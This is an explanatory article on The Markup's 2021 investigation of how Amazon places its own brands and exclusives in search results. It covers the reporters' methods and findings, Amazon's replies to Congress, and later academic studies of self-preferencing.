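# The Markup's 2021 investigation of how Amazon ranks its own brands in search results

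## Amazon's house brands and the searches The Markup collected

In October 2021 The Markup, a nonprofit American newsroom that reports on technology companies, published an analysis of how Amazon orders the products on its search pages. Two of its journalists, Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin, had run thousands of popular searches and recorded where Amazon placed its own brands and other brands. They found that Amazon put its own products first far out of proportion to their number. Amazon replied that most of those listings were marketing placements, not search results. Members of Congress took up the findings in an argument over self-preferencing, which is when a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it.

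### A marketplace whose owner also sells

Amazon opened in 1995 as an online bookshop and in 2000 began letting other merchants sell through its site. By 2018 these third-party sellers accounted for 58 percent of its sales of physical goods, according to The Markup. Amazon earns money from them through fees, storage, shipping and advertising, but it also competes with them by reselling goods it buys from other companies and by selling products under its own brands.

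Jason Boyce, a seller in The Markup's story, faced both kinds of competition. His company began listing basketball products on Amazon in 2003, at Amazon's invitation, and Amazon then started selling the same Spalding basketballs for less. In 2007 Boyce and his brothers launched their own brand, Harvil, reasoning that Amazon could not undercut them on a brand they owned. Around 2017 he searched for terms like "bocce ball" and "air hockey table" and found that the top results included very similar products from Rally and Roar, a brand sold only on Amazon. The brothers sold the business.

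The House Judiciary Committee (2022) called Amazon's dual role as marketplace operator and seller an inherent conflict of interest, because the company can see what customers search for and buy, and can use its control of the marketplace to favor its own products. Amazon regards store brands as an ordinary part of retail. David Zapolsky (2019), its general counsel, wrote to Congress that private-label goods made up about 1 percent of its sales, compared with 18 to 85 percent at chains such as Walmart, Costco and Trader Joe's. The Markup measured Amazon's size by its share of U.S. online purchases, which was about 40 percent, while Walmart was second with 5 percent. Zapolsky preferred to use Amazon's share of all U.S. retail, which was under 4 percent, arguing that shops and websites compete for the same customers.

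The number of brands Amazon has depends on whether the count includes brands that other companies own but sell only on Amazon. Amazon uses the phrase "our brands" for these as well as for brands it owns, such as Amazon Basics and Solimo. Some of the exclusive brands come through a program called Amazon Accelerator, which promises more exposure in return for extra fees and sets a price in case Amazon later buys the brand. The Markup counted both groups, plus Amazon devices such as the Kindle, as Amazon brands and exclusives.

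The Markup's reporters used trademark records and company statements to identify more than 150 brands that Amazon had registered or owned. TJI Research, a market research firm, put the number of brands exclusive to Amazon at 598 in 2019. Amazon told Congress that year that it had 45 brands with about 158,000 products. *Amazon Private Label Brands*, a tally by Marketplace Pulse, a firm that tracks online retail, covers 406 brands but only 23,142 products, and attributes more than 57 percent of sales to Amazon Basics.

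Revenue estimates differ just as much. Amazon reported $3 billion in private-label sales for 2019. Analysts at SunTrust Robinson Humphrey, an investment bank, estimated $15.6 billion for the same year and expected $31 billion by 2022. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, since SunTrust included the brands of Whole Foods, the grocery chain Amazon owns, while Amazon did not specify which brands its figure covered.

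### What a shopper sees on a results page

The main part of an Amazon results page is a grid of products. On a desktop computer it usually has 60 places, four across and fifteen down, and Amazon's page code tags each listing in it as a search result. Banners and scrolling rows of promoted products, under titles such as "top rated from our brands", sometimes appear outside the grid. The most valuable place is the top spot, at the upper left. A consultant who used to work at Amazon told The Markup that the first three items on the page get 64 percent of clicks.

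Many listings in the grid are advertisements, labeled "sponsored". A seller bids on a search term such as "curtains" and pays only when a shopper clicks. ProPublica's *Amazon's New Competitive Advantage*, a June 2020 investigation, gives a typical range of about five cents to $20 a click. The highest bid does not always win, because Amazon also weighs the product's sales, stock and relevance to the search.

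Other listings are unpaid. To rank them, Amazon says it considers how often customers buy an item, how well its title and description match the search, its price and whether it is available. These listings are usually called "organic", though The Markup and Amazon differ on which listings count as organic.

In spring 2020, Amazon introduced the label "featured from our brands". Listings with this label appear in the search results grid among the others, often in the top spot. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Giving Up Advertising Revenue to Promote Its Brands* (2020) explained that these listings come from Amazon's advertising system, which replaces the word "sponsored" with the new label and gives the Amazon product the first advertising slot. Nobody outside Amazon can bid for that slot while Amazon occupies it, and Amazon forgoes the fee it could have charged. Amazon calls this merchandising.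 The Markup treated any listing in the grid as organic unless it was visibly marked "sponsored", so it counted "featured from our brands" placements as organic search results.

### What Amazon told Congress in 2019

In June 2019 the House Judiciary Committee opened an investigation into competition in digital markets. Nate Sutton, Amazon's associate general counsel for competition, testified under oath before its antitrust subcommittee on 16 July. According to the House transcript, the subcommittee's chairman, David Cicilline, asked whether Amazon used its data to change an algorithm in favour of Amazon-branded products. Sutton replied that algorithms "such as the buy box" aim to predict what customers want to buy, and that "we apply the same criteria whether you're a third-party seller or Amazon". When Cicilline asked again, this time about directing people to Amazon products and pushing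 competitors down, Sutton said the algorithms were "optimized to predict what customers want to buy regardless of the seller".

That testimony is less specific than it sounds. The buy box is the panel on a product's page that sets the default seller when several merchants offer the same item, and it does not rank different products. A system could also ignore the seller but still factor in the brand.

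In his written follow-up, *Questions for the Record*, Cicilline asked whether Amazon's algorithm considers whether a merchant uses Amazon's warehousing and delivery service, whether the merchant has bought ads, and "whether a product is private label sold by Amazon". Amazon's *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2019), submitted through outside lawyers on 11 October, stated that its algorithms "do not take into account" any of these factors "when ranking shopping results", which is the claim The Markup set out to test.

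The question covered only private-label products, not the brands that other companies own and sell only on Amazon. The answer covered ranking, and Amazon described promotion in other answers in the same document. It wrote that it highlights its private brands in marketing when it thinks they will interest customers, and that it chooses between showing other companies' ads and showing "merchandising placements" for its own brands. It added that it reserves no advertising space for those brands, which had taken up 2 to 3 percent of the space eligible for sponsored listings in each month since July 2018. The House Judiciary Committee later complained that the answers never explained how sponsored listings differed from search results.

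### Earlier reporting

Journalists had already found Amazon promoting its own products. In 2016 Capitol Forum, a subscription news service on antitrust, examined hundreds of listings and found that Amazon put its own clothing brands first in the row titled "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought". In 2020 ProPublica found that, for dozens of search terms from diapers to lightbulbs, Amazon gave the top spot to its own products and did not let other companies bid for it. Amazon told ProPublica that this was "a normal part of retail that's happened for decades". On 13 October 2021, the day before The Markup published its investigation, Reuters published Kalra and Stecklow's *Amazon accused of copying products and rigging search results*, which reported on thousands of pages of internal documents from Amazon's Indian business. The documents described copying other companies' products and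 manipulating search results to sell Amazon's own. One of them, a 2016 report on private brands, described using "search seeding" to raise the rankings of AmazonBasics and Solimo products.

JT Meng, a former manager of Amazon house brands, explained that technique to The Markup. Employees copied a competitor's search ranking to a new Amazon product, so that it appeared just below the competitor even with no sales or reviews. Meng said Amazon no longer allowed this by the time he left in 2016. The Indian documents and Meng's account are direct evidence of intent, which cannot be shown by counting search results. But they concern one country and an earlier period, so they could not establish whether Amazon's American search pages favoured its brands in 2021, or how often.

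Julia Angwin, then The Markup's editor-in-chief, made a similar point in a newsletter on the investigation. Anecdotes from sellers and former executives leave readers wondering whether the cases are typical, and she thought readers could find out only from numbers. Jeffries, an investigative reporter, and Yin, a data journalist, did the research and analysis, which The Markup says took a year. The Markup (2022) credited six other people on the team when it announced that the series had won a Gerald Loeb Award for consumer reporting.

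### Collecting the searches

Jeffries and Yin first needed a list of things people search for. The Markup's published methodology, *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results*, describes two sources. The first was autocomplete, the suggestions a search bar offers as a shopper types. The reporters entered each letter of the alphabet and the numbers from 0 to 19 into the search bars of two retail sites and saved the suggestions, collecting 7,696 queries from one site and 3,806 from the other. The second source was Seller Central, Amazon's website for merchants, which publishes popular searches. From it they took the top 300 searches in each of nine categories for the first three quarters of 2020, 2,700 in all. After removing duplicates from the combined list, they had 11,342 queries.

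The Markup counted each query once, however many shoppers type it. The study's percentages therefore describe a list of popular searches and don't directly measure the share of all Amazon searches in which an Amazon product ranks first.

On 21 January 2021 an automated Firefox browser ran all 11,342 searches and saved a screenshot and the source code of each first page. The reporters routed the traffic through internet addresses in Washington, D.C., because results vary by location. They did not log in to an Amazon account, which kept any one person's shopping history out of the data. The study covers only one day, one city and desktop searches, and it leaves out the results that Amazon Prime subscribers would see.

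The Markup kept only the grid from each page and dropped the promotional rows, none of which appeared on more than about a third of pages. It focused on the top spot because the upper-left position was the only one that stayed the same on every page. Amazon changes the number of products in a row to fit the screen, and about one search in ten returned a single column.

Jeffries and Yin then made their largest cut, keeping only the 3,492 of 11,342 searches (30.8 percent) that had an Amazon brand or exclusive anywhere on the first page. They were studying how Amazon ranks its products against competitors, and pages with no Amazon product offered no such comparison. The resulting percentages therefore apply only to searches where an Amazon product had already reached the first page.

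The reporters also kept an earlier, more artificial set of searches as a check. Three people had looked through 1,626 products on Amazon's "Explore Our Brands" pages and written down what a shopper might type to find each one, which produced 2,558 search terms. The reporters ran a random 1,600 of them and had 1,217 left after the same cut.

### Telling Amazon's products from the rest

No public list of Amazon's brands and exclusives existed, so the reporters built one. Many results pages offer a filter that narrows the search to "our brands", and they saved the filtered results for each query. They also ran all 11,342 queries through an undocumented API, an interface that programs use to request data, which returned the "our brands" products for any search. Neither source covered Amazon's electronics, such as Kindle readers and Ring doorbells, so they added the bestsellers from Amazon's devices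 category. The three sources yielded 137,428 products, each with the ten-character code that Amazon assigns to every item.

The Markup acknowledged that the list was incomplete. The filter alone caught 70.3 percent of the products that Amazon had tagged "featured from our brands", so the reporters needed the other sources. The total also falls short of the 158,000 products Amazon had reported to Congress, even though that figure left out exclusives. Still, the list only had to cover products that appeared in these searches. Any Amazon product it missed would have counted as a competitor's, making Amazon's share of the top spots look smaller than it was.

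The Markup used the list to sort listings into three groups. Listings with a visible "sponsored" label went into the sponsored group, whoever made the product. Unlabelled listings that matched a code on the list were classed as Amazon brands or exclusives, and all others as competing brands. Under this rule, Heinz ketchup is a competing brand even when Amazon sells and ships it.

To learn who sold and shipped each item, the reporters also collected the pages of 125,769 products. They call a competing brand "entirely unaffiliated" when a third party both sells and ships it. A technical problem delayed this step until February, two to four weeks after the searches, and by then 3.9 percent of the products were no longer available. The reporters excluded those from calculations about sellers or shippers. In May they collected a random 2,500 of the pages again, and 16.1 percent of the 2,103 that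 still showed a default seller had a different one. Some of the seller data was therefore probably out of date, but the delay did not affect which products counted as Amazon's.

The Markup put the product list, the API responses, examples of the saved pages and the code for the analysis on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. Outsiders can rerun the calculations but not the original searches, because the pages from January 2021 no longer exist on Amazon's site. The Markup also released a browser extension, Amazon Brand Detector, that draws an orange box around Amazon's brands and exclusives as a person shops.

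Five outside experts reviewed all or part of the method before publication: Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, Rebecca Goldin of George Mason University and Sense About Science, Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, Michael Ekstrand of Boise State University, and Juozas Kaziukėnas of Marketplace Pulse. Marketplace Pulse had traced the "featured from our brands" label to Amazon's advertising system the year before. The Markup also gave Amazon its findings, data and code, and Amazon did not object to how the reporters had collected or analysed the data.

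## The Markup's case that Amazon puts its own brands first

### Who gets the top spot

The simplest evidence is a count. The Markup worked out what share of all the listings in its 3,492 searches belonged to each group, and then in what share of the searches that group held the top spot. If Amazon had shuffled every page at random, the two percentages would be about equal. They were far apart:

| Group | Share of all listings | Share of top spots |
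|---|---|---|
| Sponsored listings | 17.3% | 59.7% |
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |

Sponsored listings held the top spot in most searches. In the other 40.3 percent, Amazon brands and exclusives came first about 680 times and competing brands about 725 times, even though competing brands had more than 13 times as many listings. A listing for an Amazon brand or exclusive was therefore about 12 times as likely to come first as a listing for a competing brand.

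Entirely unaffiliated products, meaning competing brands that third parties both sell and ship, made up 5.8 percent of listings. Amazon brands and exclusives made up the same share, so the two groups' shares of the top spots can be compared directly. The unaffiliated products took only 4.2 percent of those spots.

Amazon's advantage was concentrated at the top of the page. Its brands and exclusives appeared in the top spot 3.5 times as often as in any other position. Competing brands filled most of the middle of the page, except for a few rows that were mostly ads, and unaffiliated products clustered in rows nine to thirteen. The spike in the top spot looks more like a separate placement than the effect of a formula that raised every Amazon product a little, which would probably have lifted them throughout the upper rows. Consistent with this, 83.9 percent of the Amazon products in the top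 spot carried the "featured from our brands" label. Amazon also listed one of its own products more than once in 9.2 percent of searches, but it never repeated an unpaid listing from a competing brand.

The 1,217 generic searches, which the reporters kept as a check, gave a similar result. Amazon brands and exclusives made up 8.2 percent of listings and took 24.9 percent of the top spots, while competing brands had 73.5 percent of listings and 10.8 percent of top spots. Three people wrote these searches while looking at Amazon's products, so the results were bound to include more Amazon listings. But Amazon's share of top spots was about three times its share of listings in both sets, so the main result probably doesn't depend on how the reporters chose their search terms. The second set can't show whether the pattern lasted, because the reporters collected both sets in the same period.

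A count like this does not establish favouritism, because nobody expects top search spots to be proportional to the number of listings. If Amazon's products were better or more popular than their rivals, they would deserve to come first more often.

### Ratings and reviews

The Markup used star ratings as a rough measure of quality and the number of reviews as a rough measure of sales. In 65.3 percent of the cases where Amazon put its own product first, that product had a lower star rating than competing brands further down. It had fewer reviews in 51.7 percent of cases, and both a lower rating and fewer reviews in 28.0 percent.

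In a search for "cereal", for example, The Markup found Happy Belly Cinnamon Crunch, an Amazon-brand cereal with four stars and 1,010 reviews, in the top spot. Honey Bunches of Oats (5,205 reviews), Honey Nut Cheerios (11,702) and Cap'n Crunch (14,069) ranked lower, although all three had five stars. Cinnamon Toast Crunch, the better-known cereal of the same kind, also ranked lower despite a better rating and more reviews.

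In a search for sneakers, the Skechers Concept 3, a line exclusive to Amazon, ranked first. A similar Skechers sneaker that was not exclusive ranked four places lower, despite having the same star rating and 77 times as many reviews. Because one company made both, this was closer to a controlled comparison.

The meaning of the percentages depends on which competitors The Markup used for the comparison, and the phrase "competing brands placed lower" doesn't specify them. In The Markup's *Dataset from "Amazon Puts Its Own 'Brands' First Above Better-Rated Products"*, the comparison file lists, for each search, the positions of the first Amazon product and the first competing product, with one star rating and one review count for each side. This suggests that The Markup compared Amazon's product with a single rival, the highest-placed competing brand. But the column descriptions on Baselight,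 a site that hosts a copy of the data, describe the ratings and review counts as averages. Either way, the 65.3 percent figure doesn't mean that Amazon's product had a lower rating than every competitor on the page.

If the comparison was with one rival, the figures are weak evidence that Amazon's products were generally worse. Two evenly matched products would each have fewer reviews about half the time, which is close to the 51.7 percent The Markup found. If ratings and reviews were unrelated, one of two evenly matched products would trail on both about a quarter of the time, not far from the 28.0 percent it found. Only the result for star ratings clearly exceeds chance, and it counts any shortfall, however small. The figures are better evidence that ratings and reviews do not explain why Amazon's products came first, since a product ranked first on those measures should beat the products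 below it much more often.

### Predicting which product comes first

Jeffries and Yin then tested how well brand ownership predicted a product's position, compared with other traits. They used a random forest, a prediction method that combines the votes of many decision trees. After removing sponsored listings, they paired the first remaining product on a page with the second, which gave them 1,415 pairs. The model predicted which product in each pair Amazon had placed higher.

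The model had seven features to work with. Two were the differences between the products in star rating and in number of reviews. Another four were yes-or-no facts about each product:

- whether it was an Amazon brand or exclusive
- whether Amazon sold it
- whether Amazon shipped it
- whether it was among the three most-clicked products for any of a million popular searches in 2020

The last feature was a random number, which gave the reporters a baseline for how useful a feature unrelated to the ranking can look by chance. They left out price, among other things, because they could not compare it fairly across pack sizes.

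A decision tree sorts each pair through a series of questions, such as whether one of the products is an Amazon brand and then whether it has more reviews. A tree with enough questions can fit its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. The reporters therefore limited each tree to three questions, trained 500 trees on random subsets of the data, and used the majority result as the prediction. To measure accuracy, they split the pairs into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every part.

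Each pair has exactly one higher-placed product, so a coin toss would pick it about 50 percent of the time. The random number on its own scored 49.3 percent. The Markup then took out one feature at a time and retrained the model, a procedure called an ablation study:

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven | 73.2% |
| Without Amazon brand status | 63.5% |
| Without difference in reviews | 69.9% |
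| Without difference in star ratings | 71.9% |
| Without "shipped by Amazon" | 71.9% |
| Without "most clicked" | 72.2% |
| Without the random number | 72.3% |
| Without "sold by Amazon" | 72.4% |
| Amazon brand status alone | 70.7% |

Removing brand status lowered the model's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, about three times as much as removing any other feature. Removing the random number, which carried no information, lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, so the other drops of around one point mean very little. The number of reviews, at 3.3 points, was the only other feature with a noticeable effect, and even that is uncertain because accuracy varied by a few points between the ten rounds of testing.

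Brand status alone scored 70.7 percent, so the other six features together added only 2.5 points. The next-best single feature, whether Amazon sold the product, scored 61.5 percent. That score may partly reflect brand status, because Amazon sells nearly all its own brands and exclusives. For the same reason, a model without brand status could still recover some of that information from the seller, so the 9.7-point drop may understate how much brand status matters.

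The Markup's main story said this result meant it could predict "in seven out of every 10 cases" whether Amazon would place a product first. The test was narrower than that, because the model only had to choose between two products already at the top of the unsponsored results. On pages that opened with advertisements, the "first" product in the pair was not in the top spot on the page.

The 70.7 percent figure is the model's accuracy across all pairs of products, not the share of pairs in which Amazon's products ranked above competitors'. When both products in a pair are Amazon's, or neither is, brand status can't distinguish them, and the model is right only about half the time. If half the pairs were like that, for example, the model would have to be right in about 91 percent of the remaining pairs to reach its overall score.

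Brand status remained the most predictive feature when the reporters instead paired the first product with the third, the fourth and so on down the page, which can hold up to 48 unsponsored products. It also ranked first on a separate measure of how much each feature contributed to the trees' predictions. This is good evidence that brand status predicts position better than ratings, reviews, clicks and the choice of seller do. It can't rule out that Amazon was rewarding something else its brands have in common, such as low prices.

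### What shoppers know

Many shoppers would not notice that a product was Amazon's. The Markup found that 42 percent of the Amazon brands and exclusives in its sample carried a label in the search results, such as "featured from our brands" or "Amazon brand". About another 21 percent had no label but had a name that many people would connect with the company, such as Amazon Essentials or Whole Foods. The remaining 37.4 percent had neither. The reporters counted a product as labelled if it appeared twice on a page and only one listing had a label, which favored Amazon.

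Amazon spokesperson Nell Rona said the company also identifies its brands with the words "Amazon brand" on their product pages. The Markup found those words on only 23 percent of the Amazon-owned products in its sample. Rona said exclusive brands would not carry them because Amazon does not own those brands. Most of the Amazon products in the top spot did have a label, so labels were missing mainly further down the page.

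To find out what shoppers expected, The Markup commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults in July 2021. Seventy-six percent recognised Amazon Basics as an Amazon brand, and 51 percent recognised Whole Foods. Few recognised the brands with less obvious names. Ninety percent did not recognise Solimo as Amazon's, and the figures were 89 percent for Goodthreads and 94 percent for Pinzon, one of Amazon's first brands, which dates from 2007.

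YouGov also asked what people expected the first unsponsored result of an Amazon search to be. Only 17 percent expected a product from one of Amazon's brands. About 21 percent expected the best seller, 17 percent the best-rated product and 11 percent the cheapest, while 33 percent were not sure. These answers add up to about 100 percent, so the survey apparently did not offer the answer "the product that best matches my search", which is close to how Amazon describes its ranking. The survey shows that few people expected Amazon to put its own products first, but it is weak evidence of what they expected instead.

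### Sellers and a former manager

Robert Gomez, whose company 4Q Brands sells the Kaffe coffee grinder, told The Markup that it took about five months to get the product into the first three results for "coffee grinder". Gomez refined the photos and description, built up customer reviews and spent $40,000 a month on Amazon advertising. Amazon then introduced a grinder from Amazon Basics and another from DR Mills, an exclusive brand. Gomez said both "ranked well right away", appearing in the top three.

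Gabriela Mekler co-founded Mumi, whose main product is a set of color-coded packing cubes. The cubes had not appeared on the first page of The Markup's searches for "packing cubes" for months. Amazon Basics had eight places on that page, only one of them labelled "featured from our brands". "Their product will always show before yours," Mekler said. But Mumi's sales had fallen by more than 68 percent during the pandemic, and Amazon tells sellers that products with better sales tend to rank higher, so the cubes could have dropped in the results without any favouritism. Gomez's account is harder to explain that way, because new products have no sales history to raise their ranking.

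Counts of search results also miss products that never reach the site. Brandon Fuhrmann, who sells kitchenware, decided not to launch a new type of dishware after he found that most of his competition would come from Amazon brands. Other sellers may have similar stories, but many whose products ranked below Amazon's refused to be interviewed, saying they feared for their livelihoods.

JT Meng, the former Amazon manager, said the company once used search seeding to give new products an immediate high ranking. Meng said his colleagues used it for all their products "for the first six months or longer". When Meng helped launch Amazon Elements baby wipes, the team seeded them against products from Huggies, Pampers and others. Sales rose so fast that the team stopped promoting the wipes to avoid taking too much of the market. Employees turned seeding off once a product was established, and its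 ranking then dropped "without fail". Employees also gave new products the "Amazon's Choice" badge by hand, even when they did not meet the usual criteria. Meng said both practices had ended by 2016, so they cannot explain the results from January 2021.

Brad Stone, the journalist who wrote *Amazon Unbound*, described the same technique in a podcast interview, using the example of Mama Bear diapers seeded against Pampers. According to the notes for the episode, *The Birth of FBA, Amazon's Private Label Brands, Antitrust and More*, the seeding lasted "at least for the first few days", a much shorter minimum than Meng's six months. Internal documents from Amazon's Indian business also mention search seeding. Amazon has rejected the claims about that business as "factually incorrect and unsubstantiated", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon India allegedly copied products and promoted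 its own versions in searches*.

### Could a competing brand reach the top?

Angwin drew a stronger conclusion than the numbers support, writing in The Markup's newsletter that "the deck was stacked against these sellers no matter what they did". She added that the team had run thousands of computer simulations and found "very few scenarios" in which a brand competing with Amazon could get to the top of the results.

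But competing brands held 20.8 percent of the top spots, slightly more than Amazon's own products, and all of these searches had an Amazon product on the first page. Sellers could also try to buy the top spot, as advertisers did in 59.7 percent of searches. In the simulations, The Markup repeatedly tried to predict which of two products Amazon had already placed higher. The simulations did not test what a seller could do to move up the page, such as cutting prices or improving a listing.

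Angwin's claim is easier to defend for a single product than for competing brands as a group. With the average mix of listings, a full page of 60 would have about 46 from competing brands. Together, those listings had roughly a 20 percent chance of taking the top spot, or less than half a percent each, while each Amazon brand or exclusive had a 5 to 6 percent chance.

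## Amazon's reply and the evidence on each disputed point

Amazon never challenged The Markup's numbers, but it objected to what the reporters had counted as a search result. Amazon spokesperson Nell Rona sent a short statement and declined to answer dozens of specific questions. *Lawmakers say Amazon reps, including Jeff Bezos, misled or 'may have lied to Congress'*, an ABC News report (Thorbecke, 2021), quotes the statement at length. In it, Amazon said, "We do not favor our store brand products through search." Amazon called listings labelled "featured from our brands" "merchandising placements" and said the label distinguished them from search results. It said it chose them using a variety of signals, starting with relevance to the shopper's query. Rona told The Markup that the listings were not advertisements either, and did not explain what the other signals were.

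Brian Huseman, Amazon's vice president for public policy, made the same argument to Congress in an unsworn letter on 1 November 2021, after the House Judiciary Committee asked Amazon to back up its earlier testimony. He wrote that The Markup's article "conflates the routine product marketing many retailers engage in" with the results Amazon returns for a search. He acknowledged that Amazon "might occasionally surface promotions for its own products", under "featured from our brands" or one of two similar labels. He also wrote that Amazon had explained the difference in its October 2019 written answers to David Cicilline. The committee found nothing new in the letter. It pointed out that Amazon never used the word "organic" in those answers and had described sponsored listings as part of the shopping results pages.

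Whether "occasionally" is fair depends on which searches are counted. By The Markup's percentages, a labelled placement held the top spot in about 570 searches, which is 16 percent of the 3,492 searches the reporters analysed and 5 percent of the 11,342 they ran.

Amazon also sent a lawyer from an outside firm to speak with committee staff three times that November and December. The lawyer said Amazon was "adamant" that its search algorithms did not factor in whether Amazon sold a product, but brought no documents to support this. The lawyer added that Amazon had not looked into The Markup's findings as closely as it had into an earlier Wall Street Journal report on its use of sellers' data. The lawyer's assurance about the algorithms was also narrower than Rona's, since a ranking can ignore who sells a product and still take its brand into account.

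### Search results or advertisements

The code behind Amazon's pages tags the labelled placements as both search results and ads, though Amazon says they are neither. Each placement has the same search-result tag as everything else in the grid, and also the same tag as a sponsored product. The second tag fits Marketplace Pulse's finding that the placements come out of the advertising system. However, tags are only names that programmers give to parts of a page, and they can't settle what a listing is.

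In The Markup's *Amazon puts its own brands first above better rated products* (2021), Mary Engle said that Amazon is advertising when it promotes its own goods on its own pages, "whether or not money changes hands". Engle had retired the year before as associate director for advertising practices at the US Federal Trade Commission. She did not say that Amazon had broken the rules, and thought it would take an investigation to decide whether the words "featured from our brands" tell shoppers enough. The YouGov survey doesn't address that question, because it asked about brand names and what people expected to see first, not how they understood the label.

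If Engle is right that the placements are ads, they are not evidence that Amazon's search ranking favours its brands. But Amazon would then be running ads without the word "sponsored", in a slot that no rival can bid for while Amazon occupies it.

The Markup gives two figures for the share of Amazon's top-spot products that were placements of this kind. According to its methodology, 83.9 percent carried the visible label and had the "sponsored" tag in the code. According to its news story, 87 percent had the hidden tag. The Markup does not explain the difference of about 20 listings. Those listings may have had the tag but no visible label, in which case Amazon had not labelled all of its placements as clearly as Rona said.

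### The top spot without the placements

The Markup's published percentages allow a rough estimate of its count on Amazon's terms. Amazon brands and exclusives held 19.5 percent of the top spots, and 83.9 percent of those were labelled placements. The placements therefore took up 16.4 percent of all top spots, which leaves Amazon with 3.1 percent. The figures below, apart from the first row, are derived and do not appear in The Markup's work.

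| | Amazon brands and exclusives | Competing brands |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all top spots, as published | 19.5% | 20.8% |
| Share of all top spots, without placements | 3.1% | 20.8% |
| Share of the top spots that remain | 13% | 87% |
| Share of unsponsored listings | at most 7% | at least 93% |

The 7 percent is an upper limit because it still includes the placements. Using the news story's 87 percent instead would lower Amazon's share of the remaining top spots from 13 to 11 percent.

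Among searches that did not open with a placement, Amazon's products came first about 110 times and competing brands about 725 times. A listing for an Amazon product was about twice as likely to come first as a competitor's, down from about 12 times as likely when placements are counted. The calculation is rough because it excludes entire searches. A better test would remove only the placement and see which product came next. If Amazon tends to use placements where its products are already popular, the excluded searches are the ones where its products would have done best without them.

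Most of the gap The Markup found therefore comes from a slot that Amazon deliberately fills with its own products. Whatever Amazon calls these listings, "Amazon puts its own brands first" accurately describes the page, and a competitor that moves down a place loses clicks. The claim that Amazon misinformed Congress about how it ranks shopping results is weaker, because it depends heavily on treating placements as search results. Amazon's claim that its search is neutral looks stronger, but nobody has proved it. A twofold lead across more than 800 searches is too large to be chance, but it could reflect either mild favouritism or products that sell well.

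The random forest, in which brand status was the best predictor of position, has the same weakness. The reporters removed visibly sponsored listings before training it but kept the placements, so the model may have learned mostly that placements appear first.

### What else brand status could stand for

Amazon says it shows people what they will want to buy. If its brands are cheaper or more popular than the alternatives, a neutral ranking would put them near the top, and whether a product was an Amazon brand would predict its position without causing it.

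Price is the most obvious gap in The Markup's data. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, criticise the reporters for leaving it out. Amazon lists price among its ranking factors, in a disclosure that European Union rules require. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, found that Amazon's brands were about 30 percent cheaper than otherwise similar products, so leaving price out probably made brand status look more important to ranking than it is.

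The Markup acknowledged that it also lacked sales figures, click-through rates and return rates, and that its list of most-clicked products did not cover everything in its searches. The reporters had Amazon's "best sellers rank" but couldn't use it to compare products, because the same item might rank 214th in Beauty & Personal Care and third in Bath Salts.

Better sales data alone would not settle the matter, because search position and sales affect each other. Jason Boyce, who became a consultant to Amazon sellers after selling his sporting goods business, told The Markup that when sellers turn off their ads, "you lose organic rank within days". Ads bring sales, and sales improve a product's unpaid ranking. Free placement in the top spot should do the same for an Amazon product. A researcher who adjusts for sales would count the effects of Amazon's promotion as merit.

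The data came from logged-out desktop searches made in one city on a single day. This limits how widely the exact percentages apply, but it is less of a problem for the comparison between brands, because it gives no particular reason to expect a bias towards Amazon.

Keeping only pages with an Amazon product on them has a bigger effect on how the findings sound. Amazon's products came first in about 680 searches, which is 19.5 percent of the searches The Markup kept but only 6 percent of all those it ran. But this selection did not create the gap between Amazon's share of listings and its share of top spots, because the reporters chose pages by which products were on them, not by their order. If Amazon had shuffled each page at random, the two shares would still have matched.

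### Searches by real shoppers

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay studied searches by real shoppers instead of using an automated browser. In the summer and autumn of 2022, they recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and what Amazon showed them. They analysed 3,019 searches by 184 people, with 228,281 listings, and the results included any personalisation by Amazon. Only 19.7 percent of the searches returned any Amazon-owned brand.

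The researchers used a regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each product trait was associated with a higher position among the products in the same search. Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products on average. After the researchers adjusted for price, ratings, reviews, delivery, stock and how well the title matched the search, the lead shrank to 3.8 places. The traits that The Markup could not measure, or measured only roughly, do matter, but they and the other traits together explained only a little over a third of Amazon's lead.

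For comparison, sponsored listings had a lead of about 6.5 places. Other well-known brands, such as Heinz and Duracell, had no statistically significant lead, so familiarity alone is unlikely to explain Amazon's. The estimate for Amazon stayed between 2.9 and 3.9 places when the researchers changed which listings or searches they included. Farronato and colleagues could not see how often shoppers in general clicked on or bought each product, and they accepted that differences in those rates might justify the higher ranking.

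Amazon gave much the same answer as it had in 2021. A spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon preferences its products over competitors’ in search, new research finds* said the study "misrepresents the difference between search results and merchandising placements". The objection has some force, because the browser extension treated "featured from our brands" as one sign of an Amazon brand and the researchers reported no separate result without those listings. But about a quarter of the Amazon-brand products in their data counted as sponsored, so the adjustment for sponsorship may already have accounted for some of these placements, and Amazon's brands still had a lead after it.

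### Amazon Basics in Europe

Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost the opposite. They measured each product's visibility across the whole site instead of its position in particular searches, using data from Sistrix, a search-marketing firm that records the results of a million Amazon searches a day. The measure counts only unsponsored results, and a product scores highly if it ranks near the top, where shoppers are most likely to click, for terms that many people search for.

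One study compared Amazon Basics products with up to five close substitutes that other merchants sold under their own private labels. The data cover Amazon's German, French and British sites from May 2020 to 23 January 2021, two days after The Markup ran its searches. After adjustments for price, sales rank, ratings, reviews and Prime delivery, Amazon Basics products were 46 percent less visible than their rivals in France, 48 percent less in Britain and almost 50 percent less in Germany.

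This study is the best evidence for Amazon's position, but it contradicts The Markup less directly than it seems to. It covers only Amazon's best-known brand and no American searches. If Sistrix classed Amazon's labelled placements as sponsored, the study also leaves out the listings that produced most of The Markup's result. Adjusting for sales rank is also a problem, because promotion can increase sales. If Amazon Basics batteries sell well partly because Amazon promotes them elsewhere on the site, they would appear to get too little unpaid visibility compared with rivals that sell equally well, even if the ranking treated every brand alike.

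Jürgensmeier and Skiera also tested whether a product becomes more visible when Amazon is the seller. They followed 2,276 products for which Amazon and other merchants took turns as the default seller. Of eight samples, only the French bestsellers showed a significant difference, a gain of 4.9 percent. The results support what Amazon's lawyer told the committee. They provide little evidence about brands, because each product stayed the same when its seller changed.

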